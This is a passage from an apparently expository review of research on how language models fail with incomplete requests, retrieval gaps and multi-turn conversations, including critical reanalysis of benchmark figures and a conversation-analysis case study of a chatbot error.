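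An agent could ask for the missing detail, but these agents often failed to notice that it was missing, and often went ahead without asking even when they did notice. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) suggests why noticing can be hard. It separates ambiguous requests, which have more than one reading, from clear requests that lack a fact needed to solve the problem. "When does the museum open?" is ambiguous in a town with two museums. "How long will it take me to walk to the maritime museum?" is clear, but the answer depends on where the user is. A model can spot the competing readings of an ambiguous request from the request itself. But nothing in the walking question points to the missing location, so a model can silently assume that the user is at the station.

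Asking also helps only if the model asks for the missing information. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user wants a figure from a company's tax table but doesn't say that they mean 2019. One model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user repeats the question, and the model gives a wrong total, 131,028. Another model asks which period the user means and then correctly answers 73,260. Both models would get credit under a scheme that only counts clarification requests.

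*Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) therefore judges a clarification by whether the answer improves the search that follows, instead of prescribing a correct question. Its benchmark has 518 pairs of complete and incomplete queries. Even a model that knows when to ask may not use the reply well. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) used signals inside open models to decide when the models should ask a simulated user for more information. This worked almost as well as telling the system exactly which questions were incomplete, but it didn't reliably beat letting the models answer as usual. They conclude that the remaining problem is mostly how models use a clarification.

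### Complete questions that the model answers only in part

Sometimes the user supplies every detail and the model ignores one. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) introduces the term "intent hallucination" for such cases and divides them into omission, where the model leaves out part of the request, and misinterpretation, where it responds to something the request doesn't contain. The paper's benchmark, FAITHQA, has 20,068 problems. About 5,000 test omission by asking for lists, stories or poems that meet several conditions. The other 15,000 or so test misinterpretation by withholding a text the task requires, for example by asking the model to compare three articles and supplying only two.

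In one omission example, a user asks for three explorers from Spain who circumnavigated the globe. GPT-4o's list includes Ferdinand Magellan, with a note that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag.

The scoring method, called Constraint Score, works as follows.

1. A language model breaks the request into separate conditions.
2. It sorts them by importance. Conditions about subject, action, place and time are mandatory, those about quantity and other qualifiers are important, and the rest are optional.
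3. It marks each condition as satisfied or not.
4. The score is 10 × (total weight of the satisfied conditions) / (total weight of all the conditions).

The request about explorers has three mandatory conditions (they are explorers, they circumnavigated the globe, they come from Spain) and one important one (there are three of them). If each mandatory condition has a weight of 3 and the important one has a weight of 2, the weights add up to 11. A list that breaks only the condition about Spain meets conditions worth 8, so it scores 10 × 8/11, or about 7.3.

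Hao and colleagues present GPT-4o's list as factually accurate but unfaithful to the request. But Magellan also fails the circumnavigation condition, because he died in the Philippines before his expedition completed the voyage, and a grader needs factual knowledge to check conditions like this one. The score should therefore be 10 × 5/11, or about 4.5.

The score also depends on how many conditions the request has. If a request has ten equally weighted conditions, a reply that breaks one of them scores 9, which Hao and colleagues count as strong adherence, even if the broken condition is the one the user cared about. The share of replies that satisfy every condition is easier to interpret. The table gives the lowest and highest shares among the seven models Hao and colleagues tested, all from 2023 or 2024.

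| Task | Replies that satisfied every condition |
| --- | --- |
| Lists of facts | 20% to 57% |
| Stories | 8% to 38% |
| Poems | 7% to 60% |
| Judging a reply, with one text missing | 7% to 29% |
| Relating three articles, with one missing | 7% to 22% |
| Summarising three articles, with one missing | 4% to 11% |

Current models probably do better, since the study included no reasoning models. GPT-4o was also both the grader and one of the models tested. Hao and colleagues compared the method's scores with people's scores on 1,000 replies and found much closer agreement than with a simple request to rate the reply out of ten. However, some of that agreement is unsurprising, because the people had to calculate their scores from the same kind of list of conditions.

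The paper's results do not support two of its conclusions. The first is that performance consistently falls as conditions are added. On the lists of facts, it fell in 16 of 21 comparisons between easy and hard requests, but Llama 3 70B did clearly better on the harder requests in two of its three topics. The second is that fact-checking catches fewer of the larger models' intent hallucinations. In the paper's data, a larger share of these models' hallucinated replies contained a factual error, so fact-checking should have caught more of them.

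If a request is complete, the user isn't to blame when the model omits part of it, but the model could have done so for more than one reason. GPT-4o may have lost track of "from Spain", or it may have remembered the condition but been unable to think of three names. The note about Magellan's birthplace suggests that it hadn't simply forgotten. Hao and colleagues report that models often acknowledge a mismatch and then give the answer anyway, especially when it involves someone famous. Niimi's models similarly offered conference papers when they couldn't recall ten journal articles. A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by repeating the condition at the end of the request, and then separately asking the model to name explorers from Spain who made the voyage.

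Problems with a missing text are more like the questions without a subject, because the model can't do the task with the information it has. Some models invented the missing article and discussed it as if it were real. Others said they were making up a hypothetical article, which at least lets the user object. Still others changed the task. When asked to judge how well a reply answered a missing question, they judged how well it summarised the article.

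### When the supplied pages lack the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents and a model answers from them. Another possible cause of hallucination is then that the documents may not contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test for this that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A context is sufficient for a question if it contains the information needed for a definite, plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

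Given this definition and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort several models' answers on three benchmarks, and the results suggest where to look first for the causes of hallucinations.

| | Model's answer is right | Model's answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient context | The system worked as intended | The model misread the pages or failed to combine them, or the pages are wrong |
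| Insufficient context | The model used stored knowledge, inferred the rest or guessed | The search missed the answer, and the model should have abstained |

Better searching alone would not have prevented every error, because the models gave a fair number of wrong answers even with sufficient context, usually more often than they abstained. Supplying documents also made them less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents but only 52% with them. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any material may make a model more confident.

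Models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. They could answer many of these questions without the context. Some questions had only two possible answers, and sometimes the pages supplied a missing fact that the model could combine with what it had learned in training. A system that always declined when the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, which raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%.

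The test does not check whether the pages are true. If last year's page gives an opening time of nine, it is sufficient context for "When does the maritime museum open?" even if the time has since changed. A model that copied the page correctly would then give the wrong answer, "At nine", which would go in the top right cell of the table with real misreadings. Joren and colleagues did find cases in which the source conflicted with the official answer. Under their definition, context can also be sufficient without showing which person the user means. Pages about one Mia who plays basketball and another who plays volleyball are sufficient for "What sport does Mia play?" because they contain the answer for either Mia.

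### Finding the stage that failed

If the answer didn't reach the model, an engineer needs to know where it was lost. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 types of error across four stages. The museum examples are invented.

| Stage | What the system does | How it could lose the opening time |
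| --- | --- | --- |
| Chunking | Splits documents into passages | The hours end up in a passage that says "the museum" but doesn't name it |
| Retrieval | Finds passages that resemble the question | It returns passages about the museum's history |
| Reranking | Reorders the passages and keeps the best | It ranks the passage with the hours too low to pass on |
| Generation | Writes the answer | The model has the passage but gives the closing time |

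In one real case of bad chunking, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer used "the country" instead of the name, so the search system missed the passage. The model gave a vague reply about location and climate, and someone who saw only that reply might have blamed the model.

Leung and colleagues built a question-answering system of this kind and an automatic classifier for its errors. Working backwards, the classifier attributes an error to generation if the model received enough of the relevant passages, and to reranking if relevant passages dropped out between retrieval and generation. Otherwise, it checks whether key concepts from the question appear in the relevant passages, and attributes the error to retrieval if they do and to chunking if they don't.

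The classifier attributed 272 of 832 errors to generation, 262 to retrieval, 239 to chunking and 59 to reranking. Only 34 errors were mainly fabricated content, the type people most often associate with hallucination. The mix depends heavily on the data. On a second benchmark, whose passages people had selected by hand, the classifier found no chunking errors.

These counts are approximate. The researchers labelled 377 errors themselves by the earliest stage that had gone wrong, and the classifier chose the same stage for 57.8% of them. Cohen's kappa, calculated from their table of agreements, is about 0.41. The classifier assigned errors to generation more often than the researchers did, which is partly to be expected because it checks generation first rather than looking for the earliest fault.

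A better test of the labels is whether they lead to effective repairs. Leung and colleagues split documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model, which reduced total errors from 832 to 534. Chunking errors fell to 88 and retrieval errors to 130, while generation errors rose slightly to 288. The overall improvement is real, but the breakdown by cause depends partly on how errors are classified. When the model receives more passages, the classifier is more likely to label the information sufficient, so a persistent error can be relabelled from "retrieval" to "generation" even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

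Guo (2026) argues in *The Deterministic Horizon* that diagnosing a system with several stages takes at least as many independent measures as there are stages. Leung and colleagues' results fit that argument, since their classifier needed information from every stage and still often disagreed with people. Their scheme also has no type for faults in the documents themselves, such as the outdated museum page, so an engineer who used only its 16 types might blame the model for repeating what the page said.

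### Whether a model should answer an incomplete question

Sadi and colleagues count a model as wrong if it guesses the wrong chief, but not if it asks for clarification. Other ways of scoring would also be reasonable, because people often answer incomplete questions by assuming the most likely meaning, and an assistant that asked for clarification whenever a second reading was possible would be exhausting to use. The guesses were also often good, since nearly a third of the stripped questions still got the official answer.

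The main reason to call a wrong guess a failure is that the user usually can't detect it. The models' answers seldom named the person or thing being assumed, and they didn't sound less certain when they were guesses. A deep research agent that picks the wrong time period can produce a long, well-sourced report before anyone can object.

The best response depends on how much each option inconveniences users. Suppose again that 70% of people who ask about "the museum" mean the art museum. Asking "Which museum?" takes every user about ten seconds. A silent guess avoids that delay but gives 30% of users the wrong hours. If each of them wastes an hour as a result, the average loss is 18 minutes per user, and the assistant clearly should ask. If the users are only curious, the guess may do no harm.

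A third option is to answer and state the assumption, such as "The art museum opens at nine". Only the 30% who meant the other museum have to reply, so the average time lost falls to three seconds. This is better than asking if people notice the assumption. But if one in ten of those users overlooks the word "art" and wastes an hour, the average rises to nearly two minutes, and asking is better again. So silently guessing is hard to defend when a mistake would have serious consequences, but answering an incomplete question is not a failure in itself.

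In an experiment with 180 people, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a less obvious drawback to asking clarifying questions. Participants used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two clarifying questions, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task, such as installation within a week.

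The people who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including flawed ones. They were also more likely to accept a mistake about a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Their recommendations were based partly on their answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal reply. But the two normally happen together, so a user who has just answered "Which museum?" may be less likely to notice that the opening hours in the reply are from last year.

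## Simulated conversations that reveal a task in pieces

People often leave details out of their first message and add them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that models do much worse when they receive a task this way than when they receive it in one complete request, even though they end up with the same information. Several teams have since run experiments to find out why.

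### How the experiment works

Laban and colleagues took about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and cut each into pieces they call shards. One instruction is a school maths problem about a boy called Jay making snowballs. The last column shows the answer that the information so far supports.

| Turn | What the user says | Answer so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight | None |
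| 2 | The fight is with his sister | None |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | None |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 60 / 20 = 3 hours |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours |

Three hours is a reasonable answer at the fourth turn. The last piece makes it wrong, because eight snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12. A model could still repeat three hours, although it now has every number it needs. It could also go wrong by adjusting its old answer. 24 snowballs melt in three hours, and making 24 more takes 1.2 hours, so the adjusted answer is 4.2 hours. That ignores the snowballs that melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

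GPT-4o proposed the pieces, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. The first piece always states the general aim. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and has access to all the pieces. On each turn it reveals at most one piece, choosing the one that best fits the conversation and rewording it. Nobody tells the model being tested that more information is coming. The conversation ends when that model gives a correct answer or the user runs out of pieces.

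The researchers compared three conditions:

- Full: the model gets the original instruction in one message.
- Concatenated: the model gets all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.
- Piecemeal (the paper calls it "sharded"): the model gets one piece per turn.

The concatenated condition, which presents the pieces as a list, tests whether cutting up and rewording the instruction has lost any information. If a model does well on the list but badly in the piecemeal conversation, the wording of the pieces can't be the main problem. The researchers also discarded instructions whose list version scored less than 80% as well as the original in trial runs. Good results on the list are therefore partly due to selection, but the selection also makes the piecemeal comparison fairer.

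The scoring favours the piecemeal condition. On tasks with a right answer, the model can try again after each new piece, while in the other conditions it answers only once.

### How far performance fell

The experiment covered 15 models and six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries and commands for software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents with citations. Ten runs of each instruction in each condition produced more than 200,000 conversations. The models did worse with the instruction in pieces than with the full instruction in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. When they received all the pieces at once in a list, they kept about 95% of their performance with the full instruction.

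The paper gives the size of the fall in three ways, which don't agree.

| Figure in the paper | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| A fall of 39% | The average relative loss. Models kept about 61% of their full-instruction scores, averaged over tasks and models. |
| A fall of 35% | The paper doesn't explain this figure, but the four tasks marked right or wrong show a fall of about 35 percentage points. |
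| A fall from 90% to 65% | The published scores don't reproduce this. The four right-or-wrong tasks average about 84% and 49%. |

Some models start above 90% on those four tasks, but they lose more than 25 points. GPT-4.1, for example, falls from 94% to 63%. The 39% figure is the one to use, as long as readers remember that it is a share of the original score. A drop from 80% to 49% is a 39% loss, but 31 percentage points.

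Newer models also do worse when they receive the instructions in pieces. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same six tasks, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, which appear to be the newest models with published results on this benchmark. Average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 13.7 points for Luna, 16.4 for Grok, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest score with full instructions but not the smallest fall. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so part of the apparent improvement since then comes from changes in the set-up. Luna still lost less than GPT-4o under the same conditions.

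### Aptitude and unreliability

Because models pick their words partly at random, ten runs of the same task can end differently. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues calculated two measures from the ten scores and then averaged them over all instructions:

- aptitude = 90th percentile
- unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best runs and its worst.

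An example in the paper shows why both aptitude and unreliability are needed. Suppose a model's average falls from 90% to 60% over ten instructions. It might always solve six of the instructions and never solve the other four, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten, which gives 90 for both. The real results were closer to the second pattern. On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so the best and worst runs of the same task ended about 50 points apart.

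These measures are coarse for tasks marked right or wrong. If a model solves an instruction in anywhere from two to eight of its ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100, so a drop from eight successes to two would change neither measure. A small loss of aptitude therefore means only that the model can still do the task some of the time.

Reducing the randomness of a model's output doesn't make it reliable in piecemeal conversations. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 with full instructions, but it stayed at about 30 in piecemeal conversations, even when the simulated user was also at its lowest setting. Language models aren't perfectly repeatable even at that setting, and one different word in an early turn can change everything that follows.

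### What happens during the conversations

Laban and colleagues looked for model behaviours that might explain the fall. On the programming and maths tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation averaged 30.9, compared with 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This correlation doesn't show that early attempts lowered the scores, since the problems that invite an early guess may also be harder.

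Models also seemed to build on their earlier attempts instead of starting again. Correct Python programs from piecemeal conversations were on average 27% longer than correct ones written from the full instruction. In the summaries, models neglected the middle of the conversation. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents supplied in that turn, compared with 8% for turns two and three.

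The number of pieces made little difference. The researchers recut 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, and two were enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much less reliable. But when they spread a translation task over several turns, adding two sentences each time, neither model did noticeably worse. The new sentences didn't change the earlier translations, whereas the detail that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

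### Whether the information is missing

Liu and colleagues argue that the root cause is intent mismatch, not unreliability. They use the formula that separates inferring the user's intent from carrying it out, and argue that models fail at the first step. They also argue that scale can't fix this because the conversation doesn't contain the necessary information.

Their remedy adds a second model, the "mediator", which rewrites the conversation as one complete request and sends that to the assistant. Another model writes general rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with complete instructions that had worked, using five tasks of each type. The team tested this on the four right-or-wrong tasks, with the pieces in a fixed, logical order.

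| Model | Full instruction | Piecemeal | Piecemeal with rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

These averages match the scores for the separate tasks except for GPT-5.2 with full instructions, where the paper prints 92.7% but the four task scores average 91.05%. With the corrected average, rewriting recovers about 57% of what GPT-5.2 had lost.

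Liu and colleagues also write that models of every size lose a constant share of their performance, about 60%, in the original experiment, and they take this as evidence that scale doesn't help. They seem to have confused the share of performance that models lost with the share that models kept, which ranged from about 51% to 66%.

The bigger problem is that the user has supplied every piece of the task by the last turn. Their argument does apply at turn four of the snowball problem, when nobody could know about the melting, but the user reveals that at turn five. Models given the same pieces as a list do nearly as well as with the original instruction. The mediator's success also counts against the argument. It has no information about Jay's snowballs beyond what is in the conversation, so it couldn't recover more than half of the loss if the information weren't there.

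A weaker version of their claim is still plausible. A model can have all the facts and misjudge what the user wants done with them, for example by treating the melting as a passing remark instead of a reason to recalculate. Reminding the model of the facts was clearly not enough in one comparison, where a summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 54.7%, and a memory system that retrieved earlier facts raised it to 56.5%.

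Unreliability describes how results vary between runs, and intent mismatch is one possible reason for the variation, so the two explanations don't really compete either. If a model misreads the user in half its runs, it will be unreliable, and preventing the misreadings will make it more consistent. The mediator had this effect, and it also improved average scores.

But rewriting both makes the request clearer and removes the assistant's earlier answers from its context, because the assistant receives only the rewritten request. One of the rules the system wrote for the mediator was to take facts only from the user, "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples". So the results fit a third explanation just as well, that the model's own earlier answers mislead it.

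Laban and colleagues had already run a test that supports this. They ended each piecemeal conversation with an extra user message that repeated everything the user had said. GPT-4o's average score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it received the pieces as a list with no earlier conversation. Since the final message repeated all the information, most of the remaining gap probably comes from the earlier conversation in the context.

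### Deleting or replacing the model's earlier answers

If a model's earlier answers lower its accuracy, removing them should help. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took maths conversations that revealed the task in pieces, kept the user's messages, and replaced each of the model's earlier answers with a placeholder. This recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the conversations where the change corrected the final answer, the model had originally invented a detail and carried it through several turns to a wrong answer.

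The same team tried this on real chatbot conversations, using four models and GPT-5 as the judge. Reply quality fell modestly when they removed all earlier answers. When they instead cut each answer to a one-sentence summary, replies were often as good as or better than replies with the full history. Part of the reason is that about 36% of users' later messages could stand alone, so the history mattered little for them.

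They call the harm from earlier answers "context pollution". In one case, the user asked for code that used one method of plotting data and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that suited only the first method, which caused a bug. An AI annotator found context pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. The team took the 96 replies with the three most common kinds of pollution, replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, and generated the replies again. The annotator then found no pollution in any of them.

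Huang and colleagues conclude that the content of the earlier answers causes pollution, not the length of the context. That is likely, but their test was almost bound to show this, because a new reply can't carry anything over from answers that have been removed. Checking whether the new replies were also better would have been more informative.

Li and colleagues replayed 2,973 piecemeal conversations with every earlier answer changed to "Acknowledged" and had the model write a new final answer. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. The average gap between the full and piecemeal conditions was about 19 points, so removing the earlier answers closed only about a seventh of it.

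The small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 22 points on commands for software tools but fell by 13 on programming, where earlier code is often worth keeping. On tasks graded right or wrong, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these results would have changed anyway because the model answered again. But in 40 conversations where Qwen3-14B had done badly, replacing the earlier answers raised scores by 36 points more than answering again with the history unchanged. Padding the replacements to the length of the originals made almost no difference.

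The researchers also replaced one answer at a time, then replayed the user's remaining messages and let the model rewrite its later answers. Among 237 conversations with a clear loss, 64% had at least one answer whose replacement improved the result. But most single replacements changed nothing, and about one in ten made things worse. How recent an answer was didn't predict its effect. With several attempts per conversation, some of the improvements will be luck. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

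In the snowball problem, this experiment would replace "three hours" with "Acknowledged" and test whether the model then answered "five". If the answer consistently changed from wrong to right, that would be good evidence that the earlier answer had caused the mistake. But the replay keeps the user's words fixed, and a real user might have responded differently to "Acknowledged".

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), which Laban co-wrote, helps explain why deleting the model's earlier turns works in some conversations and fails in others. Deletion works if the user's messages contain everything the next reply needs, as in the snowball problem, but fails if the user refers to something the model wrote, such as by asking it to improve the second sentence of a draft. In a test where models used software tools to help customers, deleting the models' earlier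 turns reduced every model's success rate to 0%, because the tools' results appeared only in those turns.

The paper's own method has a separate model work out the user's requirements from the user's messages alone. That model then checks the assistant's work against them and rebuilds the context if it finds a problem. On a set of difficult programming conversations, this raised the success rate from 15.8% to 64.4%. When the separate model could see the assistant's answers while working out the requirements, results on two of three tasks were worse than with no intervention. Telling it to ignore those answers didn't solve the problem. So an earlier answer may mislead both the model that wrote it and a second model checking the conversation. In the customer-service test, however, no version of the method did better than leaving the conversation history unchanged.

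These experiments show that earlier answers cause some of the failures, but not that they cause most of the fall in performance. Li and colleagues recovered little of it on average by removing those answers. Spreading the pieces over several turns may do harm even when nothing misleading comes between them.

### When the system also searches

In retrieval-augmented generation, each new message can also change what the system finds. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions that required facts from several documents into clues. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, using seven search methods and a condition without search. The user might say that a show "was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire" instead of asking who voices that cartoon character.

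Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the clues came one at a time and the system searched with everything the user had said so far. The gap between good and bad runs of the same question grew by 47%, while the best runs got only slightly worse. The main score measures how many words an answer shares with the official one, on a scale of 0 to 100. The concatenated condition lets us divide the loss into two parts.

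| Search method | Points lost by rewording the question as a list of clues | Further points lost by giving one clue per turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25, a keyword search | 11.7 | −5.2 (a gain) |
| HippoRAG2, the best with full questions | 7.1 | −0.3 (a gain) |
| HippoRAG, which first extracts names from the question | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Average of all seven methods | 5.8 | −0.6 (a gain) |
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 |

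On average, rewording the question accounts for the whole loss. Handa and Azad call this being "lost in translation". BM25 found 45.6% of the relevant passages with the original question but only 18.6% with the list of clues. Giving the clues one at a time let the system search repeatedly, which recovered some of the missing passages.

Spreading the clues over several turns can still lower scores. In a separate comparison of cases where both the full question and the piecemeal conversation had retrieved every relevant passage, the piecemeal answers scored 11.6 points lower. So some of the loss comes from models failing to combine what the search found. Models also differed a lot. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest score in both conditions but lost 5.4 points, while Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7.

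### Estimating which interpretation was wrong

Deleting all the earlier answers discards good interpretations along with bad ones. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method meant to find the interpretation that ruled out what the user wanted.

In their example, an assistant asks what departure time works for a flight, and the user replies, "Not before 6 p.m." The assistant mistakenly records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m., so every flight it then proposes will be wrong. When the user rejects one, the assistant learns that something has gone wrong but not which of its interpretations caused the problem.

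Loci starts with a list of everything the user might want and gives each recorded interpretation a score:

cᵢ = Σ b(x) × [1 − aᵢ(x)]

Here x is a possible goal, such as a particular flight, and the sum runs over all possible goals. The value aᵢ(x) is 1 if interpretation i allows x and 0 if it rules x out. The value b(x) is the estimated probability that the user wants x, given the recorded interpretations and the rejection. The score cᵢ is therefore the estimated probability that interpretation i ruled out the user's real goal.

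In an invented example, the assistant has recorded two interpretations of what the user wants from a flight, "before 6 p.m." and "direct". It proposes the only flight that fits both, and the user rejects it, leaving four others. If all the flights were equally likely at the start and each interpretation is 90% reliable, a remaining flight's weight is the product of a factor of 0.9 for every interpretation it fits and 0.1 for every one it breaks. The full method can adjust the 0.1 to reflect how likely a particular mistake is. Dividing each weight by the total, 0.28, gives that flight's probability.

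| Flight | Fits "before 6 p.m."? | Fits "direct"? | Weight | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 p.m., direct | No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 8 p.m., direct | No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 3 p.m., one stop | Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 9 p.m., one stop | No | No | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.04 |

The score for "before 6 p.m." is the total probability of the three evening flights, 0.68. The score for "direct" is 0.36. The scores add up to more than 1 because both interpretations could be wrong at once.

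If the highest score is low, Loci does not change the record. If it is very high, Loci drops the interpretation without asking. If it is in between, Loci checks with the user, which takes a turn. A question such as "You want to leave before six?" is other-initiated repair.

The researchers tested Loci mainly on guessing games, where one model tries to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions. When they inserted mistakes at the highest rate they tried, Loci's top-ranked candidate was a real mistake 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. In games with naturally occurring mistakes, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to recover than the best alternative. Part of that reduction comes from dropping interpretations without asking the user, which the alternatives couldn't do. When every method had to check with the user, the reduction was 35% to 50%. Loci also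 did better than asking the model that had made the mistakes to find them.

Loci needs a complete list of possible goals and a user who rejects a wrong proposal and doesn't change their mind. Those conditions suit booking a flight much better than open-ended advice. They also exclude users who don't notice that a proposal is wrong.

### How far simulated users resemble people

In the main experiments that reveal a task in pieces, a program plays the user. Laban and colleagues read 200 of their simulated conversations and found that errors by the simulator or the marking system affected the result in only about 2% of them. This shows that the program followed its instructions, but it doesn't show that the program behaved like a person.

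*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, by Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), tests that directly. The researchers asked ordinary assistant models to play users and ran the conversations through three detectors trained to tell human text from machine text. A conversation passed if at least one detector classified it as human. Only 10.2% of conversations passed for the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It conveyed the task accurately, but its messages were too polished and thorough. The original experiment also used an ordinary assistant model, GPT-4o-mini, to play the user, but the researchers didn't run the detectors on that model's conversations.

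Simulators trained on real users' messages sound more natural but tend to leave out parts of the task. Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 with rewards for both sounding natural and covering the task. Detectors judged it natural in 71.8% of conversations, and in 46.2% it was judged natural, covered most of the task and ended the conversation properly. The best earlier simulator met all three criteria in 14.1%. These scores may overstate how natural UserLM-2.0 sounds, because its training rewarded it for fooling a detector of a similar design.

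Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulations, because their simulated user always supplies every detail in the end and real people often don't. They cite a study in which people had to convey complete instructions through a chat and included everything only 34% of the time.

There are also reasons to expect real conversations to go better. The simulated user only adds the next piece and never objects to a wrong assumption. A person who reads "three hours" might reply "No, wait, I haven't told you about the melting", which is a much clearer signal than mentioning the melting in passing. Many real messages also don't depend on earlier ones. The 39% is therefore not an estimate of how much worse chatbots do in everyday use. The comparison between conditions is more dependable, because the tasks are the same and the models do nearly as well when the pieces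 arrive together.

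## Close reading of transcripts by conversation analysts

Unlike the simulated users in those experiments, real users sometimes object to a wrong assumption, and how they object can show what they think went wrong. Conversation analysts read such exchanges closely, usually in a few transcripts and sometimes in just one.

### How analysts work

An analysis has roughly five steps.

1. Record people doing something they would have done anyway. With chatbots, the log often exists already.
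2. Transcribe the recording. For speech, many analysts use a notation by Gail Jefferson that marks pauses, overlaps, audible breaths and changes in pitch. A chat log needs no transcription.
3. Take the turns in order and ask what each one treats the previous one as doing.
4. Collect similar cases and compare them.
5. Study the exceptions. A case that doesn't fit may refute the proposed pattern. It may also support it, if the participants themselves treat the departure as unusual.

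*I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) adapted these steps to study how people respond to chatbot errors. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Erdal kept 97,729 conversations that were in English, had at least six turns, contained no code blocks and had little text flagged as toxic.

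Erdal searched for user turns that began with words like "no" or "actually", or used words like "wrong" early on, and found four suitable conversations. Browsing turned up a fifth. In these five, the chatbot tended to apologise near the start of its reply to a correction. Erdal then searched for two such apologies in a row and got 161 matches, of which 19 were suitable. This brought the total to 24 conversations, and Erdal analysed six in detail.

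### An exchange about an asteroid

In one of the six, a user asked GPT-4 to describe the asteroid Perdix. The reply was nearly 300 words long and began with a catalogue number, 11195. The user wrote, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?"

In that turn, the user treats the number as a mistake and does not respond to the rest of the reply. Erdal calls the turn a "counterinforming" because the user presents knowledge that conflicts with what the chatbot just said. The user softens the correction by phrasing it as a question, as people often do with each other, leaving open the possibility that the user is wrong.

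The chatbot treated the question as a correction. It apologised, agreed that the number was 8758 and went on describing the asteroid. The user ignored the description and wrote "why did you say 11195? did you hallucinate?" Because the user asks for an explanation, an analyst can see without guessing that the user had expected one along with the apology.

The word "hallucinate" then became a trouble source too. The chatbot said that the confusion was "not a hallucination" but an error. When the user persisted, it said that it couldn't hallucinate because it didn't have human sensations. The user meant the technical sense of the word, but the chatbot responded to the everyday sense. The user then pointed out that hallucination by AI was "a widely known phenomena". Erdal suggests that the model may have missed the technical sense because its training data ended in September 2021, before that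 use became popular.

The chatbot explained the metaphor but again described its mistake as "incorrect information being provided". The user asked where the chatbot had "found this incorrect information being provided", as if someone had supplied the wrong number. The chatbot replied that there was no specific source and that it had possibly mixed up two pieces of information. The user dropped the subject and asked for "a brief overview of Perdix (8758)". Erdal takes the number in brackets as a sign that the user no longer relied on the chatbot to get the number right.

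The chatbot gave a wrong number and corrected it in its next reply, so a count of errors would include one mistake. A close reading also shows eight more turns in which the user tries to find out how the mistake happened, and a second misunderstanding that grew out of the first.

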